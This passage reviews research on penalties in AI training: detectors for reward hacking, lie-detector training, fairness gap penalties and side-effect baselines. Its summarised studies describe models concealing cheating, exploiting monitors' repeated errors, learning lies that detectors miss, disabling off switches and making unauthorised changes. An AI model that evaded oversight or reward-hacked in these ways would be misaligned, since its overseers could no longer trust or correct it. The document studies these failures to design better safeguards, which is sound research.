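The detector in this example never flags honest work. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that a detector with false positives can make a penalty too strong as well as too weak. They model AI systems as populations whose copies multiply at different rates. A copy that evaluators judge to be serving itself, and not people, loses a fraction π of its growth. Evaluators misjudge a share ε of copies, and complying costs a copy a share c of its growth. The model has four types:

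| Type | Growth, relative to an unpenalised self-directed copy |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display (self-directed, but passes as compliant) | 1 − c_D |
| Escape (multiplies outside human control) | 1 − c_E |

Here c_D and c_E are the costs of display and escape. Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\,\epsilon}\;<\;\pi\;<\;\frac{\min\{c_D,c_E\}-c}{\epsilon\,(1-c)}.$$

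In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces growth by 0.10, display by 0.15 and escape by 0.20, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Compliant copies then grow fastest when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. At a penalty of 0.1, self-directed copies grow fastest. At 0.3, compliant copies do, with a growth of 0.873 against 0.850 for display. At 0.9, the growth of compliant copies falls to 0.819, and display copies grow fastest.

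False positives create the upper bound. Compliant copies are sometimes penalised by mistake and display copies never are, so raising the penalty slows the growth of compliance relative to display. If evaluators made no mistakes, compliance would grow at 0.90 whatever the penalty, always faster than display. In this example, there is no upper bound when the error rate is below about 5.6%, and no penalty favours compliance when it is above about 27%.

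Lo and Zhao use one error rate for both kinds of mistake. With separate rates, only false positives affect the upper bound, while missed violations raise the lower bound. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more cheating usually produces more false positives too, which reduces the largest penalty developers can safely use. In the example with easy and hard tasks, if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest work, any penalty above 6 would make the undetected variant the best option even on easy tasks.

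Harm from exceeding the upper bound is over-regularisation, because the penalty is too large. This harm may take a long time to appear. At a penalty of 0.9, display outgrows compliance by only 3.8% per generation. If display copies start out a million times rarer, they need about 370 generations to catch up, and until then the penalty seems to work. Self-directed behaviour then prevails, as it would have without a penalty, so the penalty has lost its effect.

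*hacktrace* (2026) measured how false positives affect honest work when coding models are trained with a detector-based penalty. It used two detectors, one trained on records of behaviour and one based on self-reports. Of the honest solutions that passed their tests, one detector scored 17% above 0.5 and the other 9%. Under the plain self-report penalty, only 6.2% of attempts late in training were honest passes. When the researchers removed the penalty on scores below 0.5, the figure was 17.1%, though cheating then made up a larger share of passes, at 5.2%. False positives therefore led to many fewer honest solutions, but removing the penalty on low scores did not reduce cheating. It would have done so if the penalty had been above Lo and Zhao's upper bound.

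The study also suggests that a trial at a low weight can favour the wrong detector. At a weight of 0.5, over steps 140 to 240, 94.8% of passes were cheats with the behaviour-trained detector and 40.9% with the self-report detector. At a weight of 1, over steps 260 to 360, the figures were 0% and 50.9%. The comparison at a weight of 1 used four pairs of runs, and the confidence interval for the difference was 1 to 100 percentage points.

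### When concealment pays, and two alternatives

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, treats a penalty as a form of natural selection and derives the conditions under which it favours concealment. In this model of reinforcement learning, a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces reward by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating yields more reward than honest work. In the paper's example, concealment reduces reward by 0.4 and avoids an average penalty of 1.2, so concealed cheating yields more than open cheating on every task. Its reward of 0.6 is higher than that of honest work on hard tasks and lower on easy ones.

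Tasks that nobody can solve are the worst case. Hochberg finds that if cheating and concealing it reduce the reward only slightly, only near-certain detection deters concealment. Suppose that cheating earns a reward of 1, which is forfeited if the cheating is detected, and that cheating and hiding it subtract 0.05 in total either way. Honest work earns nothing, so concealed cheating has a higher expected reward unless the detector catches it at least 95% of the time.

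A fine on top of the forfeited reward lowers that requirement. With a fine of 1, catching 47.5% of concealed cheats is enough. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that an AI provider writes the training objective and can set fines as high as it likes. With large enough fines, even rare audits deter every type of agent, if evidence survives concealment and agents cannot learn in advance when audits will happen. If agents can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from making violations or concealment less profitable. Gans and Holden also find that under stronger auditing, the violations that still occur are better hidden. False positives also limit the use of large fines. A fine of 100 with a false-positive rate of 1% reduces the reward for honest work by an average of 1.0 per task, which is more than honest work earns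 on any task in the example.

Hochberg examines two alternatives to using a penalty alone: withdrawing the reward for cheating, and rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved. Hochberg finds that these alternatives do not always select for concealment, though they may sometimes do so. Hochberg also proposes a test that compares the training detector with an independent one.

The effect of withdrawing the reward depends on whether it relies on the same detector as the penalty. If developers repair the task so that cheating earns nothing, the open shortcut is worth 0 and the variant −0.4, and honest work is best on every task. If they only cancel the reward for flagged outputs, the open shortcut still earns 0.2 and the variant 0.6, so the variant remains best on hard tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches in training on coding tasks. The developers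 tested each submission in a separate environment and removed files that could reveal the reference solution. They also gave zero reward to passing submissions that a judge classified as successful hacks.

The reward for reporting that a task cannot be solved needs to be set carefully. In the example, a reward between 0.6 and 0.9 makes reporting the best option on hard tasks and leaves honest work the best option on easy ones. Above 0.9, the system would report every task as unsolvable unless someone checked. Even with a reward between 0.6 and 0.9, it would stop attempting hard tasks that it could sometimes have solved. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) discusses a similar collapse, in which penalties for errors lead a model to refuse every question, including those it can still answer, once answering them all would lose points on average.

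### More training and less safety

The catch rate in these calculations is fixed, but training can change it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more reward than compliance, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers intend. More training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

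If the detector in the example at first catches the variant half the time, the variant earns 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.5, or −0.15, and honest work is the best option even on hard tasks. If further training reduces the catch rate to 10%, the variant earns 0.45 and becomes the best option, although the fine is the same. A better detector delays the switch. Baum accepts that this helps but calls the result a cat-and-mouse game, in which even one loss for developers may be unacceptable if an AI system can cause major harm.

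Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can distinguish it from training on tasks may learn to obey the rules only there. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, make this argument more general by comparing an agent that always complies with one that complies only where someone would notice a violation:

| Episode | Difference in behaviour | Difference in reward |
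|---|---|---|
| Training would notice a violation | none | none |
| Training scores the episode but would miss a violation | the conditional agent violates the rule if that completes the task | the conditional agent earns more |
| Outside training | the conditional agent violates the rule when it pays | none |

If one training task in a hundred can be completed only by an unnoticed violation, an agent that commits violations only when they will go unnoticed completes one more task per hundred than an agent that always complies. The always-compliant agent does not do better in any episode. Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for how strongly training rewards task success. They expect that reducing it, for example by giving credit for an honest report of failure, would make violations rarer but not impossible. For the most serious prohibitions, they recommend removing the agent's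 ability to commit the violation.

These arguments establish what the reward favours, but Baum and colleagues say explicitly that the arguments do not predict what a given training run will produce. An advantage of one task in a hundred may be too small for training to pick up. Training also improves honest work. If it raises the reward for honest work on hard tasks from 0.3 to above 0.6, the undetected variant is no longer the best option, however good the system is at avoiding detection. The outcome depends on whether the system improves faster at honest work or at avoiding detection, and that can differ between tasks. In at least one case, a 2025 study recounted by Lo and Zhao, strong training against flagged reasoning led models to conceal misbehaviour instead of abandoning it.

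### Realistic and simulated detectors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda measured how a detector's errors, the size and form of the penalty, and task difficulty affect the outcome. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had a loophole, and ran each set-up with ten random seeds. They counted a run as reward hacking if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers fell below half the original model's rate.

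Wong and colleagues first trained models on the standard problems without a detector, and all ten runs ended in reward hacking. They then penalised outputs flagged by a probe or by a much larger language model acting as judge, each set to a false-positive rate of about 5%. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. When tested with the loophole closed, models trained against the judge were only slightly better at programming than the original model, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

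For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated detectors prevented cheating and preserved programming skill at least as well as realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy. A realistic detector repeats its mistakes, so a model can learn their pattern, which is impossible when errors are random. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work during training.

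Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate simulated detector, cheating earns an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, if 35% of honest attempts succeed. Their figures correspond to rewards of 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, and a penalty of 3. With those values, an honest attempt earns more on average than cheating once the detector's accuracy exceeds 1 − p/2, where p is the honest success rate. That threshold is 82.5% when 35% of honest attempts succeed and 70% when 60% do.

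Four judges scored about the same on a fixed set of examples before training, but the more capable ones generally kept more of their accuracy during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. In three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges that had played no part in the training also fell, by 30% to 34%, so a developer who kept one of them in reserve would have missed much of the same cheating.

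The researchers varied the penalty in three ways:

- **Weight:** the fine was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct answer.
- **Sensitivity:** they changed the detector's threshold so that it flagged more or fewer outputs.
- **Form:** they fined outputs in proportion to the detector's score, applied a fixed fine above a threshold, or simply dropped flagged outputs from training.

The larger the penalty was relative to the rest of the reward early in training, the fewer runs ended in reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65). Penalties with a low weight or low sensitivity did nothing to stop it, because the model could incur an occasional small penalty and still hack the reward. Larger penalties also correlated with a greater loss of probe sensitivity, though more weakly (0.24). At the highest weight, with penalties proportional to the score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave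 only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged outputs prevented the main loss of probe sensitivity but did not stop all reward hacking, and it did not help with judges.

These results support Lo and Zhao's lower bound more clearly than their upper bound. Overall, stronger penalties reduced the share of failed runs, even when degenerate runs counted as failures. The degenerate runs show that a large penalty weight can do serious harm, but this harm is over-regularisation unless the same weight helped at lower optimisation pressure.

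Easier training problems reduced reward hacking with or without a detector. When the original model could solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%. When hacking occurred, it began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the lower rate was not just a result of ending the runs too early.

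One possible explanation is GRPO's scoring. If one of 16 answers succeeds by cheating and the other 15 fail, its score is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight others succeed honestly, its score is only 0.9 above, so training reinforces it much less, and no more than each honest answer.

Wong and colleagues tried combinations of easier problems, more sensitive thresholds and better detectors on two other tasks. On medical questions, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combined changes cut reward hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of training without the loophole. In the biography-writing task, where the model could gain reward by inventing facts, an improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe had detected 68% of the cheating in its own training data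 but only about 30% of what emerged as the model trained.

These results do not establish a reversal, because all the unmonitored runs on the standard programming problems ended in reward hacking, so a detector could not increase that share. The penalties did change how visible the cheating was. If developers had planned to screen finished outputs with the same judge, its 43% loss of accuracy could have made the penalty harmful overall, as in the example with discarded outputs, but Wong and colleagues did not measure harm after screening.

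### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which the incentive to deceive remains despite a lie detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information given earlier. They trained the detector on language models' internal activations, using 5% of the data, and used it to help label the rest. They scored a truthful answer 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. The score of 2 represents raters who prefer the false answer because they do not notice the lie.

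If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the truth earns once t exceeds one third. The detectors caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false positives the researchers allowed. If they had caught lies at random, lying would have had almost no advantage over telling the truth, even with the weakest detector. Yet some models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, which suggests that training had concentrated on lies the detector tended to miss.

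Three conditions made the difference:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with low detector sensitivity and a weak KL penalty | deception rates could exceed 85% |
| GRPO, with sufficiently high sensitivity or a sufficiently large β | honest policies |
| DPO, at realistic sensitivities | deception rates below 25% |

GRPO trains on answers that the model generates, so it can find and reinforce new kinds of lie. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it has less opportunity to explore. A more sensitive detector leaves fewer high-reward lies to find.

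The KL penalty also helps, by penalising the policy for turning a rare lie into a common one. An undetected lie earns 1 more reward than the truth, the same gap as between outputs A and B in the earlier example, so a lie that the reference policy tells 1% of the time stays rare at β = 1 but becomes the usual response at β = 0.1. This protection depends on an honest reference policy. Cundy and Gleave started from Llama models whose developers had already trained them to be honest, and warn that results might differ for other models.

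*Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025), a summary of the research, describes a "backfire effect" with poor detectors, in which more than 80% of answers become deceptive. This is worse than the honest starting model, but without the detector every lie would have earned a reward of 2, so the same training would have favoured lying even more strongly. The weak detector did not remove the incentive to lie, and the remaining lies were ones it could not detect. Training with it would have done harm overall only if the developers would otherwise have used it to catch lies after training, or would not have trained on those labels at all.

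## Penalties on differences that can be closed from the wrong side

Some penalties apply to the difference between two quantities, such as a model's error rates for two groups of people, or the state of the world with and without an agent's actions. Training can reduce the difference by changing either quantity, but developers usually want only one of them to change. If a model makes more errors for one group, they want to reduce those errors, but an equal increase in the other group's error rate would lower the penalty just as much.

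### Gaps between two risks

A model's risk is its average loss. Suppose the risk is 0.1 in one context and 0.3 in another, and developers minimise the mean risk plus λ times the squared gap:

$$L=\tfrac12(R_1+R_2)+\lambda(R_2-R_1)^2.$$

The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_1}=\tfrac12-2\lambda(R_2-R_1),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R_2}=\tfrac12+2\lambda(R_2-R_1).$$

With a gap of 0.2, the derivative with respect to the lower risk is 0.5 − 0.4λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 1.25. Gradient descent then raises the lower risk if the two risks can change independently. At this gap and λ = 2, it lowers the higher risk more than four times as fast as it raises the lower one. The lower risk starts to fall again once the gap is below 1/(4λ), or 0.125, so its rise is temporary if the higher risk can keep falling.

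If something such as noisy labels keeps the higher risk at 0.3, the lower risk rises until the gap is 1/(4λ) and stays there. Its final value is 0.175 for λ = 2 and 0.275 for λ = 10.

This can produce a reversal. Suppose the lower risk is already at its minimum of 0.1, while the higher one starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below 0.3. Each training step changes each risk by 0.01 times its derivative, and λ is 2.

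| Training steps | Mean risk with penalty | Mean risk without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 0.235 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 0.236 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 0.236 | 0.200 |

The penalty helps for the first 25 steps because it makes the higher risk fall faster. After that it is harmful, because the higher risk has reached its minimum and the penalty only holds the lower risk up.

In a neural network the same parameters determine both risks, so a step that lowers one often lowers the other. If the gradients of the two risks are equally long and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the lower risk rises only when

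$$\lambda>\frac{1+c}{4(1-c)(R_2-R_1)}.$$

For a gap of 0.2, this threshold is 1.25 at c = 0, 3.75 at c = 0.5 and 23.75 at c = 0.9, so the problem is worst when the two contexts have little in common.

### Consistent safety behaviour across prompts

A language model may refuse a harmful request made plainly but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines penalties meant to prevent this. An existing method, V-REx, penalises the variance of a model's risk across versions of a prompt. Some versions, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check, and Wang and colleagues call these versions anchors. A judge model scores the open-ended versions, and the trained model may learn to exploit it.

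Their main theorem covers a model that does better on the anchor than on the open-ended version. If the gradients of the two risks are not parallel and the penalty weight is large enough, the parameters can move in a direction that lowers the objective while raising the anchor's risk. The proof uses the component of the anchor's gradient that is orthogonal to the open-ended gradient. A small move along it leaves the open-ended risk unchanged, so the objective improves only because the anchor gets worse. The threshold is the 1.25 found above, which becomes 5 in their notation because they penalise the variance of the two risks, which is a quarter of the squared gap. The theorem shows that a harmful direction exists, but whether gradient descent makes the anchor worse also depends on how much the two contexts share.

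Their correction, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), changes how the software differentiates the penalty. It uses the anchor's current risk as a target but treats that number as a constant, an operation called a stop-gradient:

$$\Omega=(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a])^2,\qquad \nabla\Omega=2(R_o-R_a)\,\nabla R_o.$$

Here R_a is the anchor's risk, R_o is the open-ended risk, and sg is the stop-gradient. The penalty's gradient no longer contains the gradient of R_a. In the earlier example at λ = 2, the derivative with respect to the lower risk changes from −0.3 to +0.5, so training lowers that risk.

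Wang and colleagues caution that this result applies only to the penalty's own gradient. The rest of the objective and the shared parameters can still make the anchor worse. If the gradients are equally long, λ is 2 and the gap is 0.2, the anchor's risk still rises when the cosine between the gradients is below about −0.38.

AIR also lowers the open-ended score when it is higher than the anchor's. This is deliberate, because an unusually high score from a judge may come from reward hacking. But if the model really is better at the open-ended version, AIR reduces a real ability. The correction determines which score moves, so developers have to know which one to trust.

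Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics problems. The first three rows of the table give percentage accuracy on single prompts of the kinds used in training. The last three rows are for prompts built differently, and give the percentage of problems on which the model got every version right.

| Test | GRPO alone | With variance penalty | With AIR |
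|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, single prompts | 96.9 | 82.2 | 98.5 |
| Moral reasoning, single prompts | 75.4 | 58.2 | 85.5 |
| Mathematics, single prompts | 93.8 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Safety, every version right | 13.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Moral reasoning, every version right | 14.7 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics, every version right | 40.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |

The variance penalty was worse than no penalty on safety and moral reasoning, and made little difference on mathematics, where a program can check most versions. This fits the theory, but Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy on the anchors alone or the penalty's weight, so part of the loss may be over-regularisation. The evidence also does not show a reversal, because they describe the penalised runs as stagnating or getting worse early in training, with no initial benefit.

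In another test, a program replaced the judge and gave full marks to any answer containing a stock refusal phrase. Models trained with and without AIR both learned to score well, but only the AIR model had learned to behave safely, according to a stricter judge.

### Levelling down in fair machine learning

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this, and use cancer screening as one example. Suppose a test detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first figure to 70% makes the groups equal, but it misses 200 more cancers for every 1,000 patients with cancer in the first group, without helping anyone in the second. It is also easier for a developer to make a classifier worse by moving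 a threshold than to improve it, which usually takes better data.

Fairness penalties on image classifiers can make every group worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on celebrity photographs with fairness penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between groups in the share of true cases detected, but accuracy also fell for the worst-served group. Several other fairness methods had the same result. Only the paper's own method, which generates extra training images, made the classifier more accurate for that group. The usual measures of equality allow this levelling down because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies them perfectly. The image classifiers also fit their training data almost exactly, so a gap measured on that data is a poor guide to the gap on new data. The experiment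 varied the strength of the penalty rather than the optimisation pressure, so it shows that the penalty can do harm but not that its effect reverses as pressure increases.

Meta's advertising system is an example from outside the laboratory. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts its bids for housing advertisements so that the audience resembles the eligible population in race and gender. This targets the same kind of gap as a training penalty, although it is not one itself. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements with and without the system. The racial gap was over 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in every one with it. But the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12%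 more. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement.

The two copies in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may account for some of the difference. But the losses were avoidable, because splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. The gap can also be closed by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same people, because the settlement's measure counts showings rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal.

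Some levelling down may be justified. A clinic that can do only 100 scans a week may have to scan fewer people from one group to scan more from another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that limited resources make unavoidable from those that a fairness method adds. Equality may also matter for reasons other than how well each group does. For example, a public body may owe everyone the same standard of treatment, even if this leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, but find that researchers in the field rarely do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. Neither defence applies to a safety penalty that makes a model worse at multiple-choice questions, because the worse performance frees no resources and treats nobody more equally.

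Instead of penalising the gap, developers can set a minimum for each group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets them require a classifier to detect at least 70% of true cases in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate minimum for each group, which prevents the gap from being closed by worsening results for the better-off group. However, a classifier can meet any minimum detection rate by flagging everybody, so Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group.

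### Side effects and the choice of baseline

An agent can do damage that its reward does not mention, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. Side-effect penalties try to prevent this by comparing the state of the world with a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form as

$$R(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t),$$

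where s_t is the state at step t, b_t the baseline state, and d a measure of how far apart they are.

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the agent can reduce the penalty by preventing changes that would have happened without it, which is called *interference*. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, but the agent can then reduce the penalty by undoing its own useful work after it has earned its reward, which is called *offsetting*.

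Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested both baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent heads for a goal elsewhere. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In a third, which tests for ordinary side effects, the agent should push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. One of their penalties, relative reachability, measures how much harder each state is to reach than it would be from the baseline. In the table, 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired.

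| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. With the inaction baseline, it took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put it back. The zero in the vase row is for a version of the penalty that also counts delays in reaching a state. A version that penalised only losses, not delays, did not cause offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

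For each world, Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty weights ranging from 0.1 to 300, so an excessive weight does not explain the failures. The inaction baseline did much better than no penalty in the box world and much worse in the vase world, so its effect reversed between tasks rather than between levels of optimisation pressure.

*Low impact agency* (2023) adds that an inaction baseline can favour reversing an earlier action even when the reversal does further harm. For example, if a robot put a tenant's furniture in the wrong flat, the baseline would favour moving it back even after another tenant had started using it.

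### Longer planning horizons

Offsetting benefits only an agent that looks far enough ahead, because the reward for saving the vase comes once but the penalty for differing from the baseline recurs at every step. Suppose a fragile lamp stands on the shortest route to the belt. The agent loses 2.5 points by taking a detour around the lamp and 6.5 by putting the vase back later. A broken lamp and a saved vase each incur a penalty of 1 per step. The true value of a saved vase is 10, and a broken lamp reduces the total by 3.

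| Steps the agent looks ahead | Behaviour with penalty | True value with penalty | Without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | breaks the lamp, saves the vase | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3–6 | spares the lamp, saves the vase | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| 7 or more | spares the lamp, puts the vase back | 0 | 7 | −7 |

With three to six steps, the agent takes the detour to spare the lamp but doesn't put the vase back. A developer who tested the penalty on such an agent would see only its benefit. With seven steps, the agent would lose 7 points in penalties by leaving the vase off the belt, so it puts the vase back, which loses it only 6.5. If the penalty weight is doubled, it does this with as few as four steps. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase world, episodes lasted 20 steps and moving carried no penalty, so even the smallest weight was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

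Lindner and colleagues identify another problem that grows with an agent's capability. In a world where small actions have large consequences that are hard to predict, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline. An agent that cannot foresee these consequences does not count them. An agent that predicts better does count them, so doing nothing may score highest. Lowering the penalty's weight lets the agent act again, but also reduces the penalty for serious damage.

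### The stepwise baseline and attainable utility

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Comparing the current state with this baseline penalises the agent once for each action, so it gains nothing by undoing the action later. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both interference and offsetting in the 2018 experiments.

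The penalty misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. A common remedy is to simulate what would follow from each of the two states if the agent then did nothing, and compare the results. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is not enough, using an example in which an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it later closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

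Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. In their method, the agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. They define interference as present if, with the task's own reward removed, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. They prove that their method creates no incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness.

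The only way to discourage the agent from harmful offsetting is to keep rewarding it for the finished task. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could outweigh new side effects, that some tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain from avoiding being switched off. They consider offsetting unsolved because existing baselines either prevent both the useful and harmful kinds or allow both.

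Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting at any point, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would therefore incur no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it too.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) changes how a penalty measures deviation. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them, compared with doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, state it as

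$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where Q_i is the most the agent can expect to earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and a_0 is doing nothing. Dividing by the sum of the Q_i for doing nothing puts the penalty on a common scale. If doing nothing leaves two values at 10 each, and an action changes them to 12 and 7, the scaled penalty is 5/20, or 0.25.

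The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that the agent has less reason to acquire or protect abilities. In the 2018 experiments, agents with an inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses disabled their off switch, while agents with a penalty on changes in either direction did not. But the two-sided penalty also discourages improvements. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out a further problem, which is that AUP and the future-task method preserve what the agent could do rather than what the people around it could do, and the two may differ.

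### Recent tests on learned agents

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a learning agent that imagines the consequences of an action, compares them with those of doing nothing at that step, and is penalised only for negative effects. It uses this stepwise baseline so that the agent is not penalised repeatedly for one action.

Overman and Bayati replace AUP's auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust the penalty weight as harm occurs. The penalty restrained a deliberately misaligned agent on software tasks and reduced ethical violations in text games with little loss of game reward. The results are encouraging for penalties on language-model agents, but neither test lengthened the agent's planning horizon while holding the weight fixed, so they do not rule out a reversal like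 the one in the vase example. The formula also penalises an action that overseers rate as safer than the baseline as heavily as one they rate as more dangerous by the same amount.

Most research on language-model agents measures side effects without testing a penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Training can make agents more careful, but the caution may not transfer. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), models learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools, but did so much less often with new tools unless the descriptions stated the tools' effects.

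## Penalties in models that can fit all their training data

Optimisation pressure can also come from a model's capacity. A model with more parameters than training examples can usually reduce its training error to almost zero if it is trained for long enough. Training may already shrink such a model's parameters without a penalty, in which case adding one shrinks them too much. The model can also satisfy a penalty on every training example but still behave on new examples in the way the penalty was meant to prevent.

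### A hidden ridge penalty

Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the simplest case there is one feature, whose squared values in the training data add up to 10. If its true weight is 1 and the noise in the labels has a variance of 3, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary estimate by 10/(10 + λ), and the expected squared error of the estimated weight is

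$$\frac{\lambda^2+30}{(10+\lambda)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from shrinking the weight, and the second is the error from noise. The total is lowest at λ = 3.

When a model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and statistical software usually picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020) proves that, with this choice of weights, adding a very large number of random features unrelated to the label, each with a tiny variance, acts like a ridge penalty. With q such features of variance λ/q each, the predictions approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ on the original features alone as q grows.

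Ridge regression depends on the data through the matrix XXᵀ + λI, where each row of X holds one example's features. Useless random features add their own products to XXᵀ. Between two different examples, these products average out to almost nothing, but each example's product with itself adds up to the total variance of the random features, which is λ. The random features therefore absorb part of the fit to the training labels, leaving less weight for the useful ones.

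An explicit penalty comes on top of the hidden one. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty as

$$\lambda_{\rm best}=\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}-\lambda_{\rm hidden},$$

where d is the number of original features, σ² the noise variance and ‖β‖² the sum of the squared true weights. In the one-feature example, the best total is 3. If the hidden penalty is 5, the best explicit penalty is −2.

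| Explicit penalty | Error with no hidden penalty | Error with a hidden penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.531 | 0.231 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.325 |

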